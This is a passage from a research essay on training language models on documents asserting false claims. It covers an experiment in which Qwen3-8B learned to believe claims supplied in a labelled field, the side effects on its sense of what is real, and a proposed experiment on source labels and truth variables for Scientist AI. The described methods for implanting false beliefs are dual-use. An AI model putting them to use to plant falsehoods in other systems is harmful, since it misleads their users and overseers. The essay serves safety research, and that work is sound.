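A recent experiment suggests that a label can also limit the damage from false documents. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a single model that would accept any claim placed in a special field in its instructions. They generated about 10,000 false claims and, for each one, several hundred documents written as if the claim were true. During training, each document came after a field that stated its claim. The researchers calculated the loss only on the document, so the model never had to predict the field.

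A response counted as belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from, even in its reasoning. By this measure, the original Qwen3-8B model believed new claims only 9% of the time. It often acted on them, but it almost always said they came from its instructions. After training on 10,000 claims, the rate of belief was 86%.

The original model therefore kept a claim it read in a prompt separate from its own knowledge, and training largely removed this separation. Some of it remained, since the trained model abandoned a claim more readily when challenged than a model fine-tuned on documents about that one claim.

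The more relevant result for contextualisation is a side effect. Training on false documents can damage a model's general sense of what is real. To measure this, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, were real or fictional:

separation = average P("real") for real things − average P("real") for fictional things

A score of 1 means the model distinguishes them perfectly, and 0 means not at all. Models fine-tuned in the usual way, on unlabelled documents about one false claim, lost much of this ability. The model trained with labels kept most of it, although it had trained on documents about thousands of false claims.

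A likely reason is that the field already contained the false claim. The model could predict the document by reading the field, so it had less need to store the claim as true in every context. A bare warning that a document is false doesn't supply the false details, so the model still has to get them elsewhere. If this is right, a label best prevents a model from learning a false claim as true when it helps the model predict the text that follows.

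But other parts of the training may also have contributed. Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model on ordinary questions with an empty field, no field or an irrelevant claim in it, using the original model's answers as the target. This taught the model to behave normally when the field did not apply. They also added documents with true claims in the field, because otherwise the model might have learned to treat the field itself as a sign that what followed was false. The test asked whether things such as Hogwarts exist, so it did not measure whether the model had come to accept the false claims in its training documents.

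### What this means for contextualisation

These experiments do not test Scientist AI. *Negation Neglect* started with a finished language model and trained it to predict the words of a false claim. Bengio and colleagues propose a different starting point, a different loss and a separate variable for the claim's truth.

The experiments do count against the simpler plan of adding "so-and-so said" to the training data and then training a language model in the usual way. "The Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is accelerating upward" contains the whole false claim word for word, like a claim with a separate warning and unlike a direct negation such as "did not win". Putting the source and the claim in the same sentence may help a little, but a model that predicts the next word still has to produce the claim.

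Training a model from scratch could work better or worse than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning exposes a model to thousands of documents about one claim in a short time, which may overwhelm what it learned before. Slocum and colleagues found that a false claim typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. In a full training set, those documents would be a tiny share of the text, and much of the rest might conflict with the claim. But the models in *Negation Neglect* came to believe false claims even though their average belief in them was only 2.5% at the start. A new network would lack even that initial disbelief when first trained on a false claim.

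The truth variable would not solve the problem by itself. In the experiments where labels worked, they helped predict something else in the data, such as the answers about an alias or the contents of a biography. In Scientist AI, the factual observations would have to make the labels useful for prediction in the same way, which they could not do directly on subjects that have no such observations.

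### An experiment that could decide it

A direct test would start with an invented world, like the one Abreu and colleagues used to study models with many sources. Researchers would decide what is true in that world and how each source makes mistakes. Some sources would copy others, some would have a motive to mislead, and some false claims would form a coherent theory. Researchers could then calculate the exact posterior probability of each claim and compare it with a trained model's answer.

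They would train several versions on the same statements and observations:

| Version | Source labels | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | next-token prediction |
| 2 | correct | next-token prediction |
| 3 | shuffled at random | next-token prediction |
| 4 | correct | true-or-false statements, with a truth variable for each claim |
| 5 | shuffled at random | as in version 4 |

Comparing the first three would show whether labels help an ordinary language model and whether the labels' accuracy matters. Comparing the second with the fourth would show what LawZero's kind of training adds. The fifth would show whether any improvement came from the sources or only from the new loss. Training each version both from scratch and from an existing model would show whether the starting point explains the failures in *Negation Neglect*.

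The most informative claims would be those where counting assertions gives the wrong answer. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, one source that is right 70% of the time asserts it, and nine others copy that source. For some of these claims, a measurement that is 95% accurate contradicts the assertion.

| Evidence | Exact posterior | Answer if the ten sources seem independent |
|---|---|---|
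| Ten assertions, nine of them copies | 0.70 | 0.9998 |
| The same assertions and a measurement that contradicts them | 0.11 | 0.996 |

A model that ignores labels should answer close to 1 in both cases. A model that has learned only to rate popular claims as doubtful might do well on the second row but answer too low on the first. The researchers should also include popular claims that are true, so that a model can't succeed by rejecting every popular claim.

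Next, the researchers could reveal that the original source was right only half the time. The first posterior should then fall from 0.70 to 0.50, although nobody has said anything new about the claim. This would test whether the model still connects the claim with its source, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model apparently did not. The researchers should also check whether the model uses its answers in decisions and keeps to them when challenged, since Tian and Rizoiu found a large gap between direct answers and choices in a game.

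If the second version came as close to the exact posteriors as the fourth, labels would be enough without the truth variable. If only the fourth came close, that would be the first experimental support for LawZero's design. If the fourth also gave answers near 1, adding a truth variable would not have stopped the model from neglecting the labels, at least with the loss the researchers had chosen.

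The cheaper trial that Bengio and colleagues suggest starts from an existing model and would cover only one of these cases. Success would be encouraging because the model would have overcome habits learned from ordinary text, but failure would be harder to interpret, since either those habits or the method could be the cause.
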